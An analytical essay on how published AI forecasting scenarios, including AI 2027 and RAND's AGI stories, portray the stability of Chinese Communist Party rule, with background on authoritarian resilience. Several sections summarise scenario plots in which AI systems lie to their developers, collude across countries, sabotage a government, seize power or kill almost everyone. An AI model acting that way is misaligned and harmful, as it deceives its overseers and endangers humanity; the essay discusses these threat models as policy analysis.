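# How AI scenarios treat the stability of Chinese Communist Party rule

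## China's party-state and what "stability" can mean

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP, or CPC in its own English publications) has governed China since 1949. It directs the government, commands the army and oversees the courts, and eight minor parties exist with its approval. China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, so writers who imagine how very capable AI might arrive usually give China a large part. In their stories China races, steals, bargains or signs a treaty. Its government mostly seems to be the same one at the end of the story as at the beginning, with the same purposes. That may be a sensible simplification, but judging it requires knowing exactly what the writer assumes will stay the same, because "the regime is stable" can mean several different things.

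The question is pressing because the party renews its leadership at a congress every five years, and the next one, in the second half of 2027, could coincide with major advances in AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

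### How power is arranged

Analysts call China a party-state, a system in which Communist Party bodies direct the state, the army and the courts. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes interlocking party and government hierarchies that extend down to small towns. At each level the party leader outranks the government leader, so a provincial party secretary is senior to the provincial governor. The party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population.

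On paper, the party chooses its leaders by election. Under the constitution that the Communist Party of China (2023) published in English, the National Congress elects a Central Committee, which currently has 205 full members. The Central Committee meets at least once a year in a session called a plenum. At a plenum it elects the Political Bureau, or Politburo (23 people in April 2026), its Standing Committee (seven people) and the General Secretary, who is the party's top leader and must come from the Standing Committee. Between plenums the Politburo and its Standing Committee exercise the Central Committee's powers, and in practice the Standing Committee is the country's highest decision-making body. Each of its members also runs a large part of the system. One is premier and heads the cabinet, another heads the legislature, and another heads the party's discipline inspectorate.

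In practice, the choice of leaders comes more from the top than from the Central Committee. *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* (Czin 2025) recounts how Xi Jinping, General Secretary since 2012, filled the leadership at the 2022 congress with long-time associates and officials he had quickly promoted from obscurity. The Central Committee then elected them.

The party controls the army through a separate body, the Central Military Commission. The People's Liberation Army, the armed police and the militia all formally serve the party, not the country, and the commission's chairman has overall responsibility for its work. Xi holds that post as well. He is also President of China, the title foreigners hear most but the least important of the three, since its duties are limited. The commission has seven seats, but *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*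 (Loo, 2026) reported in October that after a run of purges only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, were still active on it. Another party commission, for political and legal affairs, oversees the courts, the prosecutors, the police and the Ministry of State Security.

At its October 2026 plenum, the Central Committee set the date of the coming congress, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance*, 2026). Observers widely expect Xi to take a fourth five-year term there. He has already broken the norm that a General Secretary serves two terms, and he would be 79 at the end of a fourth. Czin thinks it is less certain whether Xi will name an heir in 2027.

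The congress is the scheduled occasion for changing leaders, but the party's rules also allow changes at other times. A plenum of the Central Committee elects the General Secretary, so the committee could replace the General Secretary in any year. It can also call a congress early if it thinks one is necessary or if more than a third of the provincial-level party organisations ask for one. The party constitution allows a congress to be postponed only in "unusual circumstances".

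### Four things that "stability" runs together

A person who calls CCP rule stable may mean that the leader will stay, that the party will stay in power, that the state will hold together, or that policy will stay the same. In Chinese history, some of these have often held while others have not, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

The leader is the easiest to separate from the others. A leader exit is the departure of the top leader by death, illness, retirement or removal, whatever happens to the party afterwards. Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang Zemin as General Secretary in 2002, and Xi succeeded Hu in 2012. Both handovers were peaceful, and the party, the state and the broad line of policy continued. Political scientists who study dictatorships treat such continuity as one of several possible outcomes when an autocrat loses power. According to Geddes, Wright and Frantz in *Autocratic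 Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, someone from inside the ruling group may take over, in which case the regime persists. Alternatively, democratically elected leaders may replace the ruling group, or a different group may take over and found a new autocracy.

Regime breakdown, by contrast, means the Communist Party's loss of power. This has never happened in the People's Republic, but China's direction has changed greatly under the party's rule. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and by the end of 1978 a Central Committee plenum had turned the party's work towards economic development and opened the period of market reform that the party constitution now credits to Deng Xiaoping. Someone who predicted in 1975 that the party would still rule China in 1985 would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to infer that China's goals would stay roughly the same. An AI scenario depends on what China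 does, so its assumptions about China's goals usually matter more than its assumption about whether the party stays in power.

The word "regime" can be misleading. Geddes defines a regime as the formal and informal rules for choosing national leaders and policies. By that definition, Xi changed part of the regime when he discarded the two-term norm, even though nobody outside the party gained power. Most AI scenarios seem to need the narrower sense, in which the regime lasts as long as the party rules.

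A state holds together when orders from the capital take effect across the country and the armed forces obey one command. This cohesion can weaken even while the leader, the party and the official policy stay the same. A mild form of this is visible in China now. Anthony Saich, a China scholar at Harvard, told Loo that Xi controls the political centre but remains frustrated with local officials "who often feign compliance or remain passive". Xi himself warned in January 2026 against "two-faced" officials who endorse the centre's directives and then do as they like. This is far from a state falling apart. China last came closer to that in 1967 and 1968, when armed factions fought each other in many cities while Mao remained head of the party.

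Policy, finally, can turn under a leader who is going nowhere. In December 2022 the government dropped most of its "zero-Covid" controls within weeks, less than two months after the congress that gave Xi a third term. The opposite combination is possible too, and Czin expects it: he forecasts that a fourth term for Xi would bring increasingly turbulent politics at the top together with fairly steady policy, Taiwan being the likeliest exception. Asked whether China will be "stable" after 2027, he would have to answer yes and no. (He was writing in August 2025, before the purges of 2026.)

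Although these four kinds of stability are separate, they can affect one another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that changes of leader can lead to the collapse of a regime, and that the death of a dictator who has concentrated power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis. A scenario writer who removes Xi therefore can't assume that the other three kinds of stability will survive him, even though they survived the last two handovers.

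### Scenario sets, axes and branches

In planning, a scenario is a structured story about one plausible future, not necessarily the most likely one. A scenario set is several such stories written together so that people can test a plan against each. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories about the state of AI in 2030, from one in which progress slows to one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The British government wants its departments to check their policies against all five.

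The stories in a set differ along axes, which are uncertainties that the authors deliberately vary from one story to the next, with a plausible extreme at each end. The office chose five axes for the first edition of its AI scenarios, drawn up in 2023, which gave 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations. The team threw out the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and then had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has six axes (capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation) and scores each from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations.

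This arithmetic is the practical reason for holding some factors constant, which means giving them the same value in every story of the set. A seventh axis for Chinese politics, on the same scale, would multiply the number of combinations by five again, and the authors would still want about five stories. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any new UK government policy and explains that the stories exist to test such policies, so they can't already contain them.

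*The Futures Toolkit*, the office's method guide, has workshop participants chart each force for change by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Forces that are important and uncertain become candidates for the axes, the factors that vary between scenarios. Important but certain ones go on a list for immediate action, and unimportant ones go on a watch list or get dropped. The guide gives "Sustained economic growth in China" as an example of a well-phrased force for change. It doesn't discuss the risk that participants will chart this growth as certain. China may then grow in every scenario they write, leaving them with no plans for a China that has stopped growing.

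Scenarios normally hold some factors fixed. *A Scenario-based Approach to Strategic Planning*, which describes the technique for companies, has scenarios combine critical uncertainties with "important predetermined trends". But readers can't tell from the finished stories why a factor was fixed. The authors may have judged it certain or unimportant, needed to keep the work manageable, or never thought about it. For instance, none of the six axes in *AI Scenarios 2030* concerns who governs any country, and the stories refer to "China" as a single competitor throughout. The Government Office for Science explains why it left out British policy but gives no comparable reason for either of these features.

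A branch, unlike an axis, is a point in time at which a story splits because an event goes one way or another. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) finished one ending to *AI 2027* and then wrote a more hopeful alternative branch from roughly the same premises. A scenario could treat Chinese politics as either an axis or a branch. An axis might run from firm to weak central control in 2030. A branch might start with the death of the General Secretary in the spring of 2028, with one continuation in which a successor takes over smoothly and another in which none does. Branches are probably better for leader exits, which happen on a particular date, and axes for slower changes such as the loosening of control over local officials.

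### China as a unitary actor

A sentence like "China decides to race" treats the country as a unitary actor, with one set of aims and no internal disputes. Analysts of international politics routinely write this way about democracies as well as dictatorships, mostly for good reasons. It is brief, and it suits the poor information outsiders have. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual for intelligence analysts, lists incomplete and ambiguous information among the permanent problems of their work, and adds that foreign actors may be concealing their intentions, their capabilities or both. An analyst who cannot see the arguments inside the Politburo may do better to model their outcome than to invent factions.

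A further reason in China's case is that the party's rules are meant to produce this appearance. Only the Central Committee may decide major national policies. A lower party body that disagrees may ask for a revision, but if the higher body stands firm, the lower one must carry out the decision and keep its disagreement out of public view. Outsiders therefore hear a single position whether or not party bodies agree on it.

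China has often not been a unitary actor. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System*, from 2010, described power in China as "diffuse, complex, and at times highly competitive" and said that senior leaders could not always dictate policy as they once had. Xi took over two years later and has since concentrated authority, so the description fits the top of the system less well today, though it may still fit the lower levels. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, who holds the chair of modern Chinese studies at the University of Zurich, told Loo that officials now face punishment both for making mistakes and for failing to act, and that they respond by documenting everything and reporting the numbers their superiors want. If he is right, the leadership may not know how far the country is carrying out its orders. In a scenario where China signs an AI treaty, treating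 the country as a unitary actor therefore looks fairly safe up to the signature and a good deal weaker once thousands of officials have to enforce the terms.

Assuming that China is unitary is different from assuming that it is stable, though the two assumptions usually appear together. The first is about how many people make the decisions at a given moment, and the second is about whether that number and the country's aims stay the same over the years. A country under one man's firm control is about as close to a unitary actor as countries get, but its aims may change a great deal when he dies. Evidence that Xi completely controls the centre in 2027 would support writing "China decides" about that year, but it would be much less useful for writing about 2032.

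## How published AI scenarios portray China's rulers

In most published AI scenarios, the Chinese Communist Party stays in power, with no change of leader, until the story ends. The best known, *AI 2027*, is an exception. In one of its two endings, protests in China around 2030 grow into a coup and the party falls, because the AI it depends on has turned against it. A set of eight scenarios from RAND, an American research organisation, also fits this pattern poorly. None shows an uprising in China, but in one AI makes the party's rule more secure, and in another the fear of losing control pushes China towards war.

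Five questions distinguish the scenarios: whether China's leader changes, whether the elite splits, whether unrest in China affects the plot, whether Chinese AI companies act independently of the party, and whether the regime falls and, if so, why. An elite split here means open or organised conflict among top party, army or security leaders.

### The stories and how their authors built them

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025) by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they found the result plausible. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival, through a year in which AI takes over AI research. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend. The story then splits into two endings, depending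 on whether a committee votes to keep using the system. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, the American and Chinese AIs collude, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts the system down, trains more transparent ones and slowly regains its lead over China.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The scenarios cover every combination of whether one actor or several develop AGI and who gains from it: the United States, its adversaries, neither side, or nobody because development stops. The team chose the scenarios for their potential impact, regardless of likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

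*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, describes eight possible worlds based on three questions with two answers each. The questions are whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or level off, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems or putting its resources elsewhere. Sullivan and Feldman suggest an American strategy for each world. Jake Sullivan had to make plans of this kind as US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025.

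Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents two scenarios in *2028* (2026). In the first, the United States tightens its export controls on advanced chips, and its AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the second, the United States leaves loopholes in those controls open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic wrote the scenarios to argue for tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

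*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. The table covers the first, *The Plateau*, in which AI companies run short of good training data and progress slows. The scenario ends either in a calm period of useful, widely available AI or in a wave of automated hacking.

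| Stories | Does the leader change? | Does the elite split? | Does unrest in China matter? | Do Chinese companies act apart from the party? | Does the regime fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, race ending | No | No. Hawks and doves advise, and one man decides | No | No. The state merges them | Yes, along with every other government, when AI takes over |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | Only through the coup | No | Yes, around 2030 | No, though DeepCent's AI does | Yes. Its own AI sabotages the response to protests, and a coup follows |
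| Pavel and colleagues, eight stories | No | No | Only as a fear of losing control, in one story | No | Only in *The AGI Coup*, where AI overthrows governments in general |
| Sullivan and Feldman, eight worlds | No | No, though institutions may differ | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, two stories | No | No | No. The authors set political stability aside | No | No |
| Özcan and colleagues, *The Plateau*, two endings | No | No | No | No | No |

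No General Secretary hands over power to another in any of these 22 stories. The party loses power in three of them, each time because of AI.

### A General Secretary who always decides

*AI 2027* describes Chinese politics in the most detail of the group. Its unnamed General Secretary wants an economy built on manufacturing and distrusts software companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the party warn him that China can no longer ignore the AI race, and he commits to it fully. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's newest model on the leadership's orders. Even so, China is two months behind by August. Doves want to try another theft, while hawks urge action against Taiwan, where a single company still makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

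In the race ending, the General Secretary changes course again. Chinese safety researchers present evidence of misalignment that scares him, and he realises that sufficiently advanced AI would let the United States bring down his government easily. In November 2027 he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American President refuses.

In this scenario, China turns towards AI and then towards a treaty within about eighteen months, all under one leader. Each time, foreign events or advisers' arguments change his mind, and the country follows. Hawks and doves disagree about policy, but nobody on either side tries to replace him, misleads him or delays carrying out his orders.

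Kokotajlo and colleagues give American politics a much larger role than Chinese politics. An insider leaks a memo about the misaligned system to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and protests by OpenBrain's staff deter the White House from replacing the company's chief executive. A committee of company managers and government officials then votes on what to do next. It votes 6–4 to keep using the system in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes. OpenBrain shuts the system down only later, once its researchers have proof that it lied to them. In 2028 the Vice President runs for president on the administration's record of restraining OpenBrain. No event inside the Chinese leadership changes the course of the story in the same way.

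The August to December chapters of *AI 2027* also never mention the party congress due in the second half of 2027. This is surprising, because the scenario narrates those months most closely and the date was easy to foresee. The omission may reflect a judgement that the congress would change nothing, but the scenario does not state this, so readers cannot tell whether it was an oversight.

The way these scenarios are written probably explains part of the political calm they portray in Beijing. A writer who keeps asking what would happen next will tend to pick the most likely event, and a change of leader is hardly ever the most likely event in a given month. But an event with a 1% chance each month, to use an illustrative figure, has about a 45% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45), and a story built from the most likely steps would still leave it out. The same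 problem applies to every kind of rare event, in Washington as much as in Beijing. Better forecasting doesn't fix this, so scenarios need a second storyline to cover such events.

In the other sets, the actors are "the PRC", "Beijing" or "the CCP" rather than an individual leader. This suits short stories about the balance of power between countries, and it means succession never comes up.

### China as a switch with two positions

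Sullivan and Feldman are the most open about what they simplify. They concede that China may lack a coherent national plan and that "different institutions within the country may act differently", but they argue that China's overall behaviour will still come close to either racing or not racing. They treat middle cases as probabilities. For example, if China invests only partially in the most advanced systems, it becomes more likely to follow close behind the United States or unexpectedly catch up.

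There is a case for this approach, because an American official deciding on export controls mainly needs to know what China will do and can often ignore the reasons. If a new General Secretary cared less about AI than Xi does, the official would see China move from one end of the axis to the other and switch to the plan for a different scenario. The paper recommends that intelligence agencies watch for such moves, for instance by tracking shifts in Chinese investment.

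National spending works less well as a measure of whether China is racing to superintelligence if parts of the country move in opposite directions. For example, the leadership might spend its money on spreading existing AI through industry while one company, backed by a provincial government, pursues superintelligence. National spending would then suggest that China isn't racing, and an American government that relied on it could prepare for the wrong situation. The paper does consider that China might race in secret, but it still describes one government hiding one plan.

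Their account of what would make China start racing also leaves out domestic politics. They write that whether China races depends partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI progress and the difficulty of catching up, and that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. Both claims assume that China's leaders can read the situation and act on it at once. A Politburo in the middle of a succession dispute might read it correctly and still take months to agree on a response, and that delay could matter a great deal if a narrow lead is decisive.

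In the most dangerous of the eight worlds, where superintelligence is possible but hard to copy and China is racing for it, the paper suggests that both countries might agree to limit development. It expects such an agreement to be fragile because of mutual distrust, the difficulty of verification and the gains from cheating. The paper again leaves out another reason, which is that either country could get a new government that never wanted the agreement.

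### Stability as something AI can change

RAND's *Authoritarian Advantage* is the story that deals most fully with how secure the party is. In this scenario, AGI turns out to suit centralised governments. Automated surveillance lets them repress dissidents selectively and almost without error, and Chinese industry replaces low-skilled workers with "loyal AIs". Pavel and colleagues also expect AGI to help with the "dictator's dilemma", a term they take from the economist Ronald Wintrobe. Subordinates tell an autocrat what he wants to hear, so he lacks reliable information. A loyal and truthful AI adviser would tell him how things stand, and they think this alone could make an authoritarian regime significantly more stable.

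If they are right, AI would solve a problem that Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt complained about, that China's present officials report the numbers their superiors want. But it may help less than this suggests, because an AI adviser in Beijing would still learn about a distant county largely from what officials there enter into their computers, unless the state gave it cameras, bank records or some other way of checking.

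In this story, automation brings high unemployment to the United States and, together with disinformation and polarisation, leads to civil unrest, while China's displaced workers cause no trouble. This difference reflects an assumption that RAND's team lists for the story, that AGI will help authoritarian countries respond to the social disruption it causes. A reader who rejects this assumption should expect the Chinese half of the story to look more like the American half.

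*Mushroom Cloud Computing*, the last of the eight, imagines a less confident party and compares China's position to Japan's before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The American lead in AI is growing, and export controls deny China the chips it would need to catch up. China's main concern is "economic strangulation and faltering regime control", and it might then threaten or use force to take Taiwan. The story includes no protest, purge or mutiny, so the leaders fear losing control but do not lose it. Their fear still matters to the plot because it gives China a motive for war that would not show up in a comparison of chips and missiles.

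The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The team playing China would have to decide how much its leaders fear losing power. Leaders who expect to lose everything by waiting may take risks that more secure leaders would refuse, but a scenario that portrays China as unitary and stable gives the players no reason to consider this.

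In terms of the four kinds of stability, RAND's scenarios keep the leader and the party in place but vary the party's hold on the country. Anthropic also raises political stability in describing four fronts of the competition between the United States and China. Three are the capability of AI models, their adoption at home and their distribution abroad. The fourth is resilience, which it defines as "which countries sustain political stability through the economic transition". Anthropic calls this front important but sets it aside and writes two scenarios about the other three.

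Leaving out the regime's resilience probably makes the two stories look more alike than they should. Anthropic argues elsewhere in the paper that the need for human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this need. If so, China's government would be more secure with near-frontier AI than with AI two years behind, but neither story includes this difference. The stories differ only in what American policymakers do about chips and the copying of American models, while China's leaders want the same things in both. That is a reasonable design for a paper about export controls, particularly since the stories extend barely two years ahead.

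The public in *AI 2027* is mostly American. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and by the following summer 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. The Chinese public plays no part until the protests of 2030. *The Plateau* describes protests "in major capitals" after hackers misuse freely available AI, but does not specify whether Beijing is one of them.

### Companies that do as they are told

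Chinese AI companies have almost no independence from the state in these scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary begins nationalisation in mid-2026. Companies first have to share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. Most of the country's new AI chips go to one protected site beside a nuclear power plant. The only resistance appears in a footnote, where some companies that have already secured large chip orders for other purposes don't want to give all their computing power to the national effort. As a result, the site gets only 80% of new chips at first, rising to over 90% by the end of the year.

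The same step takes more effort in the United States. In the slowdown ending, the President wants to transfer the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. A law lets him do this, but he first negotiates with the companies' leaders, who agree in return for concessions that include a place in the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues call centralisation China's only advantage at this stage of the race. That advantage comes from their assumption that Chinese companies will comply quickly, so China would be weaker if the companies took longer.

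Sullivan and Feldman spend several paragraphs on who sets American AI strategy. They say that private laboratories drive it, that the laboratories' incentives don't always match the national interest, and that Washington can't direct investment "the way Beijing can". They don't ask who sets Chinese AI strategy. Yet Chinese companies also have investors and customers, and how far the party can steer them affects whether "racing" describes one decision or many.

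Anthropic's paper includes some evidence that Chinese companies and the party don't always take the same public position. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say openly that a shortage of chips is holding them back. One, at a large cloud company, described the effect of access to American chips as "huge, really huge". According to Anthropic, the people in China who call export controls futile are mainly party officials and state media. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the officials are trying to influence Washington. That may be right, but the difference could also mean that the companies want foreign chips while the party wants self-sufficiency. The second of the paper's two scenarios for 2028 treats companies and party as a single "CCP-controlled AI ecosystem", which leaves out any such difference.

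*Big AI*, another of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, does treat company power seriously. A few firms come to dominate the world's AI, and one ending describes what would happen if governments could no longer challenge them. The firms are American, however. Özcan and colleagues attribute Europe's stalled progress to a political cause, internal divisions, and China's lag to a technical one, hardware.

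### The loyalty of the party's own AI

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the party's fall begins when its leaders order DeepCent to use a quick fix on its AI. In January 2028 DeepCent's researchers know that OpenBrain had to shut down a misaligned system, and they suspect that theirs has the same fault. Fixing it properly would put China further behind. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick solution, and the leaders give in to wishful thinking. Meanwhile OpenBrain's AI offers the American President several strategies, and he chooses to race so hard that the United States can defeat China militarily or "destroy them from the inside without firing a shot".

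In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, pro-democracy protests spread through China around 2030. The party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. The protests lead to a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, and then to elections. The scenario gives little explanation for the protests. It explains much more convincingly that the party can't respond because it has handed its means of repression to AI systems that serve someone else.

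*Authoritarian Advantage* starts from the opposite premise, that the AI is loyal, and the party ends up safer than it has ever been. In both stories, the party relies on AI to control the population, and its survival depends on whether the AI is loyal. They disagree about whether China's engineers can make it loyal. Both make the future of Chinese politics depend almost entirely on this technical question about alignment, which is strange because party rule has depended for seventy-seven years on how leaders, officials, soldiers and citizens behaved towards one another. In both stories, that behaviour has become nearly irrelevant by about 2030.

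In RAND's *AGI Coup* scenario, a group of AI systems with their own aims gains control over large parts of society and becomes the dominant power in the world, above both the American and Chinese governments. Pavel and colleagues decline to work out how this would happen, arguing that human models of regime change have little to offer when an AI takes power. The race ending of *AI 2027* does give an account, in which the two countries' AIs negotiate a sham peace and install a joint successor. Leaders go on pretending to lead for a while, and then the machines kill them along with almost everyone else. China's form of government makes no difference in either scenario.

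An AI might also fall between perfect loyalty and betrayal, obeying whoever controls it. *AI 2027* explores this possibility on the American side. After the American companies merge, a few of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world. A small group could secretly train the AIs to obey it instead of the government, while everyone else learned to trust them. To prevent this, the committee in charge lets all its members read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI.

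The story has no matching scene in Beijing, where the temptation to seize power should be at least as strong. A security chief or general with secret control of DeepCent's models could use them to remove the General Secretary, and a General Secretary who suspected this might purge the people running the project. This kind of elite split, with AI used as a weapon, could happen without misaligned AI or mass protests. None of the 22 stories includes one.

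### Criticism, and what the authors say for themselves

*Shooting the Suns*, an essay in *The Ideas Letter*, argues that China's approach to AI grows out of its particular history. It says people there have long looked to science and technology for rescue from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and that an authoritarian state needs to keep control of a vast, fast-modernising society. The essay argues that constant talk of an AI "race" hides how differently China's state and society relate to the technology. It criticises the race framing in general, but the criticism also applies to an axis running from "racing" to "not racing". The essay also suggests that China's AI policy is hard to separate from the party's sense of security. If the party builds AI partly to stay in control, then fear of losing control should change what it builds.

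The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader, commenting under the announcement, admired the detail but objected that the plan doesn't state its political assumptions, and thought even a bare list would help. The reader doubted that politicians would adopt the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and asked why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies.

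All these objections concern Washington. The reader doesn't ask who will govern China in the 2030s, although the delay would have to last through the party congresses due in 2032 and 2037, and Xi would be 87 by the end of it. A recommendation can reasonably describe governments that follow the plan, since it aims to show what success would involve. But a decade-long plan depends more on Beijing than a forecast that ends in 2028 does, so its assumptions about Chinese politics belong near the top of the list the reader asked for.

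Pavel and colleagues at RAND make a similar criticism of their own work. They warn that because they interviewed mainly AI experts, their stories may dwell on technical matters at the expense of other things that could shape the future, and may repeat the experts' blind spots. This probably explains much of what the stories leave out. The team borrowed from a RAND technique called assumption-based planning, in which planners write down what a plan takes for granted and choose signposts that would show it was no longer true. Each of the eight stories is accompanied by a discussion of its key assumptions. The continued rule of the Chinese Communist Party isn't among them, though *The New '90s*, in which the United States comes out far ahead, does assume that AGI will not undermine "state legitimacy".

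The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which introduces its five scenarios, says that the team chose them to be diverse as well as plausible, so that officials could test policies against a range of futures. However, the axes along which the scenarios vary, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, do not concern who rules China.

The usual defence of these frameworks is that they are not meant to describe all of reality. RAND's team does not claim to cover every possible future. Sullivan and Feldman say that others could add more axes and that they expect their framework to change as evidence comes in. Adding a fourth question, such as whether China's leadership is united, would produce sixteen worlds, each with its own American strategy. It would take less work to choose the one or two worlds in which a divided Chinese leadership would most upset the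 American strategy, and write a second version of those.

The introduction to *AI 2027* calls much of the story guesswork and welcomes similar work from people who disagree. A specialist in Chinese politics could write such a scenario without disputing any of the forecasts about AI. It could keep OpenBrain, DeepCent and the whole timetable, and begin with what happens at the Party congress in the autumn of 2027.

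## Why one-party regimes last, and how often they fall

A scenario that keeps the Communist Party in power throughout assumes that one-party regimes rarely fall. Counts of how often past regimes broke down suggest that a regime like China's has a 1 to 3% risk of breakdown each year. Because that risk accumulates, it matters much more in a scenario that ends in 2040 than in one that ends in 2028, where it is minor. Researchers who study authoritarian resilience, meaning an undemocratic regime's capacity to survive crises, try to explain these counts, but they disagree about whether the conditions that kept the party in power still exist.

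### Rules that bound the leaders

After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, many China specialists, including Columbia University political scientist Andrew Nathan, expected the party to lose power. Nathan admitted the mistake in *Authoritarian Resilience* (2003) and tried to explain it. Theorists of the time thought autocracies were fragile because they relied too much on force and let one man's wishes override any rule. Nathan argued that the Chinese party had since bound itself with four sets of rules.

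Succession had become predictable. Hu Jintao had been heir apparent for ten years before the handover of 2002. Jiang Zemin served his full time in office, didn't choose his successor and left on schedule. An informal rule from 1997 barred senior leaders from starting a new term after the age of 70.

Promotion depended more on competence. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping told senior leaders to find educated, technically trained officials of about 40, and the party kept a list of the most promising. Five of the nine men on the Standing Committee of 2002 had been full or alternate members of the Central Committee in 1982. Factions still pushed their own candidates, but only from a pool that had been screened for twenty years.

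Party bodies had also learned to stay out of one another's work. The leaders who handled ideology and propaganda, for example, interfered less and less with those who ran the economy.

Finally, ordinary people could complain. They sued government agencies 98,600 times in 1999, and won or got a favourable settlement in somewhere between 27 and 40% of cases. They could also take grievances to petition offices, local legislatures and newspapers. Nathan thought these channels protected the regime because they encouraged people who might otherwise have united against the party to complain individually, and about local officials.

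Xi has damaged the succession rules most. He broke the two-term norm for party leaders and has named no heir, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency. The age rule has gone too. General Zhang Youxia stayed on the Politburo in 2022 at 72. Merit still counts in lower-level promotions, but Xi has promoted his associates to the top posts. The division of labour is weaker because party commissions set up in 2023 took over the direction of finance and technology from the cabinet. People can still bring complaints through lawsuits and petitions, but police detained hundreds of rights lawyers and activists in 2015, and newspapers investigate officials much less freely than Nathan described.

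Nathan himself acknowledged that the rules held partly because no leader had enough power to overturn them, and he was unsure whether 2002 would set the pattern for later handovers. He expected Jiang to give up the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission in March 2003, but Jiang kept it until September 2004.

Gilley (2003) replied to Nathan in the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. In *China's Changing of the Guard*, he argued that the new institutions fell far short of what a rapidly modernising country needs, because some didn't work well and others had no coherent set of norms behind them. He looks right about the institutions, because Xi would have found it harder to discard rules that the elite firmly believed in. But discarding them hasn't brought the party down. Either they mattered less to its survival than Nathan thought, or the damage will only show when the top job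 next falls vacant. Events since 2012 can't settle which, because Xi has held that job throughout.

### Why losers stay loyal

A second explanation is that a ruling party gives ambitious officials a reason to stay loyal. An official who loses a power struggle can wait for another chance, or turn against the leadership and perhaps bring it down. Waiting is attractive because the party controls the good jobs and hands them out in regular rounds, so someone passed over at one congress may do better at the next. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) describes this as the field's most prominent argument about institutions, since defection by insiders is a major cause of authoritarian breakdown.

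The argument only works if officials believe the promise of future jobs, and a dictator who can break his word at will has trouble making that promise credible. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that regular multiparty elections, even in an autocracy, can strengthen the ruling party's bargaining position against the dictator. China holds no such elections, so its officials have to rely on the party's internal rules to hold Xi to any bargain, and he has shown that he can change those rules. An ambitious official of 55 who isn't one of Xi's associates probably expects less from the next congress than his counterpart did in 2002. But he has no rival party to join, and open opposition would very likely put him in prison.

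Levitsky and Way accept that patronage matters but doubt that it explains much by itself. Ruling parties in Pakistan in 1958 and Ghana in 1966 collapsed at almost the first sign of trouble. Cuba's Communist Party, founded six years after the revolution, barely functioned for its first decade, yet the regime survived. Patronage also tends to fail when a regime most needs it. Members rushed to leave Zambia's ruling party in 1991 because an economic crisis and growing protests had made it look finished.

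### Regimes born in revolution

Levitsky and Way think a regime's origins explain how long it lasts better than its institutions do. They study social revolutions, in which a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime by force, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers set out to remake society. They find only twenty regimes since 1900 that began this way, including those of Russia, Mexico, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran.

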